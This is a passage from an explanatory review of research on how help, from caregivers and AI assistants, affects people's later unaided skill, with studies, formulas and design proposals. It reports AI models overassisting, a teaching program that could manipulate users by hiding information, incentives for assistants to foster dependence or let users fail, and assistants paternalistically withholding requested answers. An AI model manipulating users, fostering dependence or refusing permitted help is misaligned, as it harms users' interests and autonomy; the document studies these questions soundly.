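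The children who had made their own discovery also found more of the remaining functions (1.09 against 0.72), but the differences in this measure were not reliable. The researchers replaced children who would not explore or could not find a function unaided, so the approach may work less well for the learners who most need a lesson.

### When learners can count on help

In nearly all the experiments with discouraging results, the children had not asked for help. Sierksma and Brummelman have no doubt that help benefits learning when children struggle or ask for it, and they call for research on whether requested help is less threatening. The Bayesian example suggests that it should be, because an adult who helps anyone who asks is not passing judgement, and a learner who asks already believes they need help. Asking in front of classmates may still hurt the learner's standing, because it suggests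 to them that the learner needs help.

Discouragement also matters less when a task is out of reach. A learner who has no chance of opening a jar alone loses nothing by giving up sooner, and gets no reward without help. If the learner expects such help, they can also take on harder tasks.

*Young children strategically adapt to unreliable social partners* (Shannon, Conine-Nakano and colleagues, 2024) tested this last idea with four- to six-year-olds. A researcher gave each child a jar of colourful crayons, which she had secretly glued shut, promised to help if the child rang a bell, and left the room. When the child rang, she either came back and opened the jar, or came back and said she had been too busy and now had to return the crayons, which left the child with a single brown one. She then did the same with a bag of paint pens. Finally, she offered the child a choice between an easy puzzle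 worth one sticker and a hard one worth five. She said most children needed help with the hard one, and again promised to come if the child rang.

Of the children she had helped, 19 of 30 chose the hard puzzle, compared with 10 of 30 of those she had let down. The data were 3.5 times as likely if reliability mattered as if it didn't, which Shannon and colleagues call weak but meaningful evidence. An earlier version with another 60 children, who could see the puzzles, found a difference in the same direction but was inconclusive. Combining the two studies raises the ratio to 26, though the researchers had not planned to combine them.

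Shannon and colleagues explain the choice in terms of expected utility. As an invented example, suppose a child has a 10% chance of solving the hard puzzle alone and is certain to solve it with help, and that the extra effort costs as much as one sticker is worth. If $h$ is the chance that help comes, the hard puzzle is worth

$$5\,(0.1 + 0.9h) - 1$$

The easy puzzle is worth 1, so the hard one is better when $h$ is above one-third. A child who starts with the flat belief from the takeover model, Beta(1, 1), puts $h$ at 75% after two kept promises and at 25% after two broken ones. The hard puzzle is then worth about 2.9 to a child whose promises were kept and 0.6 to one whose promises were broken. The child who has been let down sensibly chooses the easy puzzle, though a teacher might see this as a lack of motivation.

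The children may have had other reasons. They may have doubted that someone who broke two promises about art supplies would give them five stickers, or been too disappointed about the colourful crayons to want a hard puzzle. Shannon and colleagues also warn that children's expectations about help can be wrong. A child used to being let down may avoid hard tasks in a classroom where help is available, and a child used to being helped may wait for help that never comes and miss the chance to discover something alone.

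The children chose before receiving any help with the puzzle, so the prospect of help was apparently enough to influence their choice. A child could offer the same prospect to a friend with a difficult knot by saying "call me if you get stuck" and walking away. The friend gets to practise, hears no judgement of their ability and has less to lose by trying, as long as they believe the child will come back.

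## What AI help does to people's unaided performance

A chatbot answers within seconds at any hour, while a friend who offers help may be slow to respond. If the finding from the glued-jar experiment applies here, such reliable help should encourage people to take on harder tasks. But it also lets them have every task done for them. To find out what people lose when they do this, researchers measure *unaided performance*, meaning how well a person does the task later without the helper. Nearly all the participants have been adults or older students, so these experiments provide little evidence about how young children respond to AI.

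### After the AI disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults. In the first, everyone worked on 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group also had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get a correct reply. They then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. The second experiment added a short pretest, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance exam.

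| Final three problems | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gaps in problems solved are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. All the differences in the table are statistically significant except the difference in skipping in the second experiment.

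For fractions, the second experiment's gap of 6 percentage points is more believable than the first's 17. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, which probably left more weak students in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on the pretest instead.

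People who had lost the AI scored lower partly because they gave up more often, but they were also less accurate on the problems they attempted. In the first experiment, they solved about 71% of these, compared with 83% for the other group. In the second, the figures were 79% and 83%.

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner, though the experiments measured neither. Getting answers in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort (a higher $C$ in the earlier rule for when a learner tries a task). People who rarely work alone also have fewer chances to find out what they can do, which could make their estimated chance of success, $\hat{p}$, inaccurate.

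A simpler explanation for the errors is missed practice. By the time of the test, the people without AI had worked through a dozen fraction problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake. Many of those with AI had mostly copied answers, so they could have done worse without losing any existing skill.

### Answers, explanations and the people who ask for them

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems without it. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group that never had AI.

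People chose for themselves what to ask the AI for, so these results don't establish that hints are harmless and answers are harmful. The remaining 37 people, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89%. The group without AI had essentially the same practice but solved 77%, so these 37 people were probably more able or more motivated from the start. Yet scores on the pretest's three easy questions did not differ reliably between the groups. An undetected difference of that size could also explain the whole gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

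Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar split among programmers. They gave 52 people two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who'd had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. They also hadn't completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

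Shen and Tamkin then watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns. The 12 who relied on the AI to write or debug their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. The 12 who asked it to explain code, or asked only about concepts, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. Two people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about the result scored 86%, while four who just pasted in its code scored 39%. These groups are tiny, and good programmers may ask better questions. Everyone was also paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and learn.

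The same pattern appears in board games. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), adults worked on Connect Four and Othello puzzles with GPT-5.5, then on similar puzzles alone. Those who typed their own reasoning tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), and those who asked for the solution tended to do worse (−0.22). The researchers gave the assistant the best next move, so the quality of its advice varied little. However, players who understand a position better also have more reasoning to type, which may explain part of the first correlation.

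### Changing the price of help

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the cost of help in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*. They had 124 adults solve logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in the right order. Participants worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without AI, then alone again. The simulated AI was always right, and each request revealed the position of one object and cost either 1.5 or 2.7 cents of the participant's bonus.

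| | No AI | AI at 2.7 cents | AI at 1.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | – | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Improvement in correct placements per minute | 1.95 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Seconds per puzzle at the end | 92 | 87 | 112 |

The last row shows the clearest effect of random assignment. People who had been offered the cheaper help were about 20 seconds slower per puzzle than people who had no AI, but no less accurate. The differences in requests and in improvement are suggestive at best, because they are significant only on a lenient one-sided test at the 10% level. People offered the more expensive help were no slower than those without AI, so having an assistant available did not necessarily slow people down.

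The other results are correlations. In the final phase, people who had asked for help placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for everyone else, but people who are struggling have more reason to ask. When Wu and colleagues controlled for initial ability, the number of requests no longer predicted how much someone improved, but the share of time they spent working before asking for help did, though only just. A person who thinks for two minutes before asking may therefore learn more than one who asks immediately, even if both make the same number of requests.

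### A chatbot that gives hints

Researchers have to assign the help themselves to separate its effect from differences between the people who ask for each kind. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any aids. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some also had a plain GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a GPT-4 tutor instructed to give hints instead of the answer. The tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions and common mistakes.

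An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports the effects on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding them to the average for the classes with books gives these scores:

| Help during practice | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Plain chatbot | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Tutor that gives hints | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 0.137 and lowered exam scores by 0.054, which is the kind of trade-off that the models of helping predict. If practice and exams matter equally and the loss recurs in every later exam on the topic, students are worse off overall from the third exam on. Students who used the tutor did best in practice and about as well as the book group in the exam, so the tutor avoided this loss but taught them no more than the books did.

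In the earlier comparison, giving a hint was riskier for the immediate task than giving the answer. Here the students with hints did better even in practice, largely because the plain chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time. So the two tools differed in accuracy as well as in the kind of help they gave. Bastani and colleagues checked whether wrong answers had misled the students. Exam scores were not clearly lower on the kinds of problem the chatbot tended to get wrong, and the students' most common message was "What is the answer?" Both findings suggest that the main problem was copying. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, so copying from them is more likely to give the right answer and may be even harder to resist.

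### How soon AI models step in

An assistant that monitors someone's work has to decide whether to interrupt without being asked. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, including Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) compared how AI models and people make that decision. The set-up resembles the takeover model in that a teacher watches an attempt and can wait or step in. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated the learners and wrote out its reasoning on each problem. The teacher saw this reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message. Four larger models and 25 people acted as teachers on 30 brain teasers.

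| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in | 94% | 74% |
| Average point at which they stepped in | 24% of the way through | 74% of the way through |
| Stepped in when the student would have been right anyway | 72% | 37% |
| Messages that gave the answer or the full solution | 20% | 11% |

Part of the difference in timing may come from the procedure, because people could also comment after reading to the end of an attempt. Stepping in was often reasonable, since the student got 24 of the 30 brain teasers wrong when left alone. But in the takeover model, a low chance of success justifies taking over early only if waiting has a downside, and here the models could have read further without penalty.

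When the models saw the whole attempt and knew whether the answer was right, they never stepped in on the six problems the student had solved. Another 25 people with the same information still stepped in 40% of the time, sometimes to praise the student or point out a faulty step. The models' early interruptions therefore seem to come partly from not knowing how an attempt would end. But telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary made little difference.

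According to the paper's abstract, the models tend to provide complete solutions, but the detailed results are less extreme. The models' most common kind of message narrowed the problem down until the solution was close (45%, against 30% for people). That is still a lot of help for someone a quarter of the way through.

Teo and colleagues also tested the simulated student on related problems in maths, code debugging and brain teasers. Compared with attempting them without preparation, its accuracy after help from the models changed by −2, −4 and +4 percentage points respectively, and none of these changes was reliable. When it saw only its own earlier attempt and whether that was right, the changes were −1, −3 and +3, so the help added almost nothing. This is weak evidence about people, because the student learned only by having the earlier problem in its prompt and couldn't practise, get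 discouraged or remember anything a week later. The scores also cover only help from the models, so they don't show whether hints from people would have helped more on related problems.

### From one afternoon to a whole term

The experiments with people described so far tested them soon after the help ended, usually within the hour. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says that the results from the Turkish school, the fraction problems and the programmers do not establish a lasting loss of skill. The same paper describes an experiment that ran for several weeks. People did better with AI in each session, but their accuracy before using it did not detectably improve over the weeks, and their accuracy on new items just after using it declined. The paper also mentions a 2024 experiment that found no later loss or benefit.

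The best-known evidence that AI help can erode a skill people already have, rather than keep them from acquiring one, comes from medicine. After several centres introduced AI for colonoscopies, the share of examinations without AI in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the drop.

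Longer randomised trials have begun to appear, and the largest found that AI improved unaided performance. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), including Hamsa Bastani, who co-led the Turkish experiment, followed 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied science and maths courses. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, such as tutors for exam practice, coaches that ask questions and simulated clients to interview. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or after a term. They then compared each class's results on exams taken without AI with those of earlier years.

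Scores rose 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools than in the waiting classes (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), so the true effect could be anything from slight to large. Most of the instructors required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before they got an answer, which fits the idea that AI does less harm when students still do the thinking. But the trial was too small to show which tools worked. The instructors also spent time rethinking their courses, which alone may have raised scores. And students in the waiting classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compared purpose-built AI with whatever students were already doing, rather than with no AI.

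A trial at the University of Maryland found the opposite. Liu, Sweet and colleagues gave some of 2,379 undergraduates access to an AI tutor built into their course (*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*). Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, with greater estimated losses for students who were the first in their family to attend university. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Final grades can include coursework as well as exams, so they measure unaided performance less directly than the exams in the 19-university trial.

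The two trials also differ in how much students took part in the rest of the course. In the Maryland trial, students with the tutor took part much less in the course's online learning system (0.90 standard deviations less). Li and colleagues found no detectable change in engagement, although their measures varied from class to class. An AI tutor may help students when it adds to their other work but leave them worse off when it replaces that work. Comparing these two trials can't prove this, because the universities, courses and tools all differed.

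Smaller studies give more reason to think that AI can teach. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for graduate school. Students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human ones, with any difference smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students who used an AI tutoring platform to prepare for science GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at about 16, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. However, 28% of the platform group and 33% of the comparison group dropped out before the final test, which could have biased the result in either direction. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that a study by one of the Maryland researchers found tentative signs that a little maths practice with AI helped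 struggling middle schoolers.

Evidence on schoolchildren is still thin. AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 studies of AI in education that can support causal conclusions, up from 20 in its March review. Only five of the new studies tested AI for students in American schools.

Students' opinions of AI help are a poor substitute for test results. In the survey for the 19-university trial, 16 times as many students said the AI tools had improved the course as said they had made it worse, which was consistent with the exam results. But in the Turkish school, students with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and students with the tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they had. An assistant that relied on its users' ratings could therefore keep giving help that leaves them less able to work alone.

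## How an assistant could weigh help now against skill later

To avoid this problem, developers could give an assistant an objective that also counts what its users can do later. (An *objective* is the quantity that a system's training or planning tries to make as large as possible.) A simple version adds the value of today's result to the expected value of the person's later unaided performance:

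$$W(a) = V_{\text{now}}(a) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,V_i(a)$$

Here $a$ is what the assistant does, such as giving the answer or teaching the method. $V_{\text{now}}(a)$ is the value of today's result minus the time and effort it takes the person. $V_i(a)$ is the value of what the person would achieve alone on later task $i$, and $z_i$ is the chance that they do that task without the assistant.

### When a lesson pays for itself

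Suppose a lesson takes 10 minutes longer than getting the answer. It then saves the person 4 minutes on each of 20 later tasks, but only on those they do without the assistant. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation is not part of any published model.) If each task has the same chance $z$ of being one of those, the lesson pays when

$$20 \times 4 \times z > 10, \quad \text{that is, when } z > 0.125$$

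| Chance of doing each later task without the assistant | Minutes saved later | Net gain from the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 30 |
| 0.125 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 1.6 | −8.4 |

A student whose later tasks are all exam questions is in the top row, as was the friend with the shoe, who had to manage alone every later morning. Somebody with an assistant on their phone all day is near the bottom. Both may learn just as much from a lesson, but the second person hardly ever uses what they learned. The case for teaching therefore weakens as assistance becomes more constantly available. It weakens further if the lesson might fail. A lesson that works half the time is worth giving only when $z$ is above 0.25.

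The calculation leaves out some reasons to teach people who nearly always have help. Someone who knows the method can check the assistant's answers faster. If that saves half a minute on each task the assistant does, the lesson breaks even at $z = 0$. Someone who can't work alone can also lose far more than 4 minutes when help is unavailable. If they would lose an hour each time, even a 2% chance of having to work alone on each of the 20 tasks means the lesson saves 24 minutes on average.

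Using $z$ to decide is also somewhat circular. A person who never learned the method has to keep asking for help, so an assistant that does every task keeps $z$ low, and the low $z$ then seems to justify doing every task.

### Teaching and hiding

*Teaching to Learn* (Çelikok, Murena and Kaski, 2020) gives a machine teacher an objective much like $W$. In its example, a program helps someone choose variables for a statistical model. Suppose the person is predicting house prices and doesn't know that including two closely related variables, such as floor area and number of rooms, makes it hard to separate their effects. The program could get a good model today by never suggesting the second variable, but the person would make the mistake as soon as they worked alone. The program could instead explain the problem, which takes longer.

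The program chooses its actions to minimise

$$g = u_1\,d_{\text{now}} + u_2 \sum d_{\text{later}}$$

where each $d$ is the distance between the person's model and the best one, for today's data and for later data they analyse alone. If $u_2$ is zero, hiding the variable is a perfectly good strategy. Çelikok and colleagues call it manipulative, because the person ends up with a model they would not have chosen had they seen all the data. They also prove that a teacher who can't improve the learner's own way of choosing must either manipulate the learner or risk a worse model.

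*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a longer formula for personal assistants. It adds task quality to the user's lasting gain in capability, then subtracts safety risk, harmful dependence and resource use. The user helps set the weights. The formula could count the same harm twice, because a person who forgets how to do something has both lost capability and become more dependent.

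### Steering people towards what they can learn

Later skill is much easier to write into a formula than to estimate while someone is working. In *Proximal State Nudging*, Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate it for driving, where a person and a computer can steer together. Ordinary shared control blends their inputs, so a novice may drive a good lap without realising how much the computer contributed.

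Their method first estimates the *learnability* of each situation $s$, meaning how much the driver could learn from being in it:

$$\phi(s) = E[R \mid s, \text{with help}] - E[R \mid s, \text{without help}]$$

$R$ is the reward for driving well. The idea of learnability comes from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's *zone of proximal development*, the gap between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. On an easy stretch of track, the driver does well with or without help, so learnability is low.

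The computer then scores several paths the car could take next and steers towards the highest-scoring one. Each path's score is $w_1\bar\phi + w_2R$, where $\bar\phi$ is its average learnability, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and $R$ is its reward. In the racing experiment, both weights were 0.5. In an invented example, a smooth path with a reward of 0.9 and a learnability of 0.2 scores 0.55, while a path into a tricky bend with a reward of 0.6 and a learnability of 0.7 scores 0.65, so the computer would nudge the driver towards the bend. The computer also helps less where there is more to learn. If it normally supplies 80% of the steering, it supplies 20% where learnability is 0.75.

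Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Half raced and half practised parallel parking. Within each task, ten people practised with nudging, ten with ordinary blended control and ten alone, and then all of them drove unaided.

In the racing task, lap times improved about five times as much after nudging as after blended control. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they had over twice as many collisions during practice. They also improved less than the nudged drivers in smoothness and in how closely they followed an expert's path. In the parking task, nudging helped mainly when the car started from an angle the drivers had not practised. In that case, the nudged group improved more than seven times as much as the blended group, though the ratio may be that large partly because the blended group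 hardly improved. The whole experiment lasted about an hour, so it gives little evidence about lasting skill.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest extending the method to AI-assisted coding, where an assistant could supply anything from part of a line to a whole function. But the learnability measure may not work well there, because it relies on help making little difference in situations that are far too hard for the learner. That is reasonable when the help is limited, but a chatbot that can solve nearly any textbook problem makes the most difference on problems the person can't start, so someone who hasn't learned fractions would get a very high learnability score for calculus.

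### Knowing the learner

For the driving experiments, the researchers estimated learnability from other novices. An assistant that tailors its help to one person needs a model of that person, and a poor model can be worse than none. *Utility-Based Adaptive Teaching Strategies Using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Grislain, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, 2023) showed this with simulated teachers and learners.

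Each learner wanted to open a door of a particular colour in a grid of squares, and some could see only a few squares ahead. The teacher watched the learner search a small grid and used Bayes' rule to infer which door it wanted and how far it could see. For a larger grid, the teacher then chose the demonstration $d$ with the highest expected utility:

$$u(d) = E[R_{\text{learner}} \mid d] - c(d)$$

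The cost $c(d)$ rises with the length of the demonstration. This is the helper's formula with $\rho = 1$, applied to teaching.

A teacher that knew how learners make decisions and watched a whole search did nearly as well as one that knew everything about the learner. For learners with a limited view, teachers that ignored the individual did at most half as well. But when the teacher saw only the learner's first ten moves and had only a rough idea of how learners decide, it did worse than a teacher that gave everyone the demonstration that was best on average. A chatbot that has read one short message from a stranger may well be in the same position.

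*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, meaning their influence over what happens next, without guessing their goal. The paper's coding assistant writes the predictable parts of a program and stops where the programmer has a real choice to make.

To train the assistant, the researchers took existing programs and had a language model estimate how likely each next piece was. The assistant learned to write the longest stretch whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 90%, 90%, 80% and 30%. The first three have a combined probability of about 65%, and adding the fourth lowers it to about 19%. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant writes the first three and leaves the fourth to the programmer.

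In a study with 18 people, 14 said they preferred this assistant to an untrained version whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants also accepted a larger share of its suggestions (8.1% against 6.2%) and deleted less of what they had accepted.

The study did not measure learning, and this kind of empowerment could hinder it. Code that is predictable to a language model may be what a beginner needs to practise. If the assistant always writes the loops, the beginner can make every important decision about the program without learning to write a loop. Training an assistant for the person's empowerment after they stop using it would require predicting what they will have learned, which the method avoids.

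### Holding back so that people keep listening

Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, also model an assistant that sometimes says nothing, but it does so to protect the user's attention rather than their skill. Their model is a POMDP, like the takeover model, and its hidden state is the user's *engagement*, the probability that they will follow advice. Useless advice lowers engagement, for example when a car warns someone about the walls of their own garage every evening.

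In the main simulation, the user always gets familiar tasks right and, without advice, gets 30% of unfamiliar ones right. The assistant's advice is always correct. Each time it advises on a task the user would have got right anyway, engagement falls by 30%. After three such pieces of advice, engagement has dropped from 1 to 0.34, and the user's chance of getting an unfamiliar task right with advice has dropped from 100% to 54%.

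In Steyvers and Mayer's model, the best policy is to advise on unfamiliar tasks and stay quiet on familiar ones. In one simulated run of 100 decisions, the user got 91% right under this policy, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. In further simulations with the same settings, the advantage over constant advice was smaller, at 86.6% against 83.6%. When the user could get only 80% of familiar tasks right without advice, constant advice was best. Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested the model's assumptions on people.

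The user's ability never changes in this model, so withholding advice can't teach them anything. An assistant meant to build skill might do nearly the opposite and advise less on unfamiliar tasks, because the person needs to practise those. The model also assumes that engagement rises when a user fails without advice. An assistant rewarded only for engagement would therefore have a reason to let people fail, although this one is rewarded for correct decisions.

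### When reliance and skill change together

The share of tasks people hand to AI probably depends on how well it has worked for them so far. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model what happens when this reliance and a person's skill affect each other over many similar tasks. The person's skill is $\theta$, from 0 to 1, the AI's skill is $\theta_a$, and $p$ is the share of tasks the person hands over. A dot means the rate of change:

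$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta\,p\,\theta\big]$$

$$\dot p = \kappa\,p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big]$$

In the first equation's square brackets, the first term is what the person learns from the tasks they do, and the second is what they forget because of the tasks they hand over. The parameter $\Delta$ sets how strong the forgetting is. In the second equation, the squared terms measure how badly the person and the AI perform. The person hands over more tasks when the AI performs better than they do and fewer when it performs worse. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how fast they adjust. The factors outside the brackets keep $\theta$ and $p$ between 0 and 1.

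If a person always hands over the same share of their tasks, their skill settles at a level that doesn't depend on where it started. With $\Delta = 2$, that level is 0.67 for someone who hands over a fifth of their tasks and 0.33 for someone who hands over half.

If the share of tasks handed to the AI adjusts to results, there are two stable long-run outcomes. The person either becomes fully skilled and stops using the AI, or loses the skill and hands over everything. A small difference at the start can decide which outcome occurs. When the person and the AI both have a skill of 0.5 and $\Delta = 2$, the tipping point is one-third of tasks handed over. A better AI lowers the tipping point for the same person, so more people end up without the skill. To preserve skill, an assistant should therefore encourage practice early, while the person still does much of the work alone.

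In the model, early gains can also hide a later loss. People less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first but eventually do worse than they would have without it, because a person who practises alone eventually becomes perfect while the AI's skill stays fixed at a lower level. If the AI made no errors, handing everything over would also give perfect results in the end. The person's lost skill would then matter only when they had to work alone, so its effect would depend on $z$.

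Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations of the model, and all kept a version of the two outcomes. In one, people also learn by studying what the AI produces. If they learn this way as fast as they forget, those who hand everything over settle at half the AI's skill instead of zero. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as a description of possible patterns and have not fitted it to data from people. But others could test its prediction that people who start on opposite sides of the tipping point will drift further apart.

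### When the user only wants the result

The main objection is that people often want only the result. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula may have no interest in learning to write formulas, and withholding the formula for their own good is paternalistic. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". It notes that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve.

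The model specification in *SIGMA* (2026) is blunter, calling it "both disrespectful and usually mistaken" to withhold help on the assumption that a person can't handle it. An assistant that withholds an answer so that someone will learn assumes, more flatteringly, that the person could work it out, but it is still deciding for them how to spend their time.

A wider worry is that assistants might act on their own idea of what is good for people. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command that includes users' instructions, and gives human autonomy as a reason.

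Scoring systems can make the problem worse. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support human agency, has a category called "Encourage Learning" that deducts 7 points for a complete solution and 5 for a method the user could follow without thinking. These penalties make sense when someone has asked to learn, but an assistant trained to avoid them everywhere would frustrate users who only want an answer.

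The objective $W$ doesn't require this. With a $z$ of 0.02, the lesson in the first example wastes more than eight minutes, so the assistant should give the answer. A conflict arises only when the calculation favours a lesson and the person doesn't want one. But the person may know something the assistant doesn't, for example that they are changing jobs next month.

The assistant could ask users whether they want a lesson. Anthropic recommends clarifying questions in some cases of uncertainty, as does OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Suppose one user in ten wants a lesson and would gain 30 minutes from it, and the question takes every user half a minute. Asking then gains an average of 2.5 minutes per user. If only one user in a hundred wants the lesson, asking loses an average of 0.2 minutes per user. People also tend to answer based on what they want at that moment. For example, a student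 with an essay due at midnight will want the essay.

Users could instead set the goal in advance, when they are under less pressure. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* proposes letting them choose between modes, including one that does the task and others that tutor or coach. This respects their autonomy, but they have to know what kind of help they need. In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined the questions that 44 undergraduates asked a chatbot during programming exercises. Fewer than a quarter of the questions specified both what the student needed to know and what form the help should take, such as a hint or an example.

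Jin and colleagues then built a tool that spots vague questions and prompts students to revise them before sending. In an experiment with 40 college students, all trained beforehand in asking for help, those with the tool remembered more a week later, by 1.1 standard deviations. With only 20 people in each group, the true effect could be much smaller. Still, the result suggests that people can direct their own learning better if the assistant helps them say what they want.

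A third possibility is to teach when the person is studying or asks to learn, and otherwise to give the result by default. OpenAI's document would allow this, since OpenAI prefers defaults that context can override, partly "to avoid being paternalistic". The weakness is that adults learn a lot at work, often without thinking of it as learning. This default would have given the answer to the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, who were doing coding tasks, and to the doctors who used AI for colonoscopies, who were treating patients.

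Developers could also keep the user involved without refusing requests. Wu and colleagues suggest interfaces that encourage a first attempt, delay help or give partial hints. *Brainrot* (2026) proposes training assistants to ask for the user's thoughts occasionally instead of always giving a long answer. But a delay that users can't switch off is still paternalistic, though less so than a refusal. Offering to explain the method after giving the answer avoids this, but the user loses the chance to try the problem first.

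### What carries over from children

Much of the reasoning in the child models applies to an assistant, which should consider how likely the person is to manage alone, what they already know and whether they will need the skill again. It should also distinguish a request from the goal behind it, as three-year-olds did with the broken cup.

The effort of teaching can lead even a caring child to tie the shoe instead, but effort matters much less for an assistant, because a longer reply takes it very little. If $C_{\text{helper}}$ is close to zero, then for any positive $\rho$ the best choice is whatever is best for the learner. So when an assistant does a task it should have taught, the more likely causes are its training and its lack of knowledge about the user.

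A child can see the friend's fingers fumble with the lace, while a chatbot may have only one typed question and no information about what the person does outside the chat. More data would help, but *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes a system that infers people's motivations from their interactions, warns of surveillance and of users' discomfort at being so closely understood. It suggests letting users edit the help the system proposes, which would also correct some of the system's mistakes.

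An assistant's mistakes are more serious than a child's because so many people use it. A child who gives a needless lesson wastes one friend's time, but if 100 million people each sit through a needless ten-minute lesson, they lose about 1,900 years in total. Scale also makes it worse to help when a lesson was needed. People who rely on the same assistant will have to manage without it during the same outage, and may find nobody nearby who remembers the method.

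A company may earn more when people depend on its assistant. If it earns a cent per request, it loses ten cents when a lesson leads someone to do ten later tasks alone. A subscription weakens this incentive because the company spends less when people make fewer requests, but someone who rarely needs the assistant may cancel. Companies can also profit from teaching, such as by selling AI tutors to schools that check exam results. Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest.

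*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) would go further and treat conversational assistants as *fiduciaries*, people such as trustees who must put a client's interests first. Companies could still seek engagement, but only where it served the user. The paper acknowledges that this duty could conflict with what users say they want, and answers that a fiduciary should advise them and let them decide.

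Finally, the caregiver in Kleiman-Weiner's model plans for a time when their help will end, but an assistant has no such end to plan for because people may keep subscribing indefinitely. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* recommends testing critical skills without assistance from time to time. Regular tests would let people see which skills they were losing while they could still decide whether they minded.
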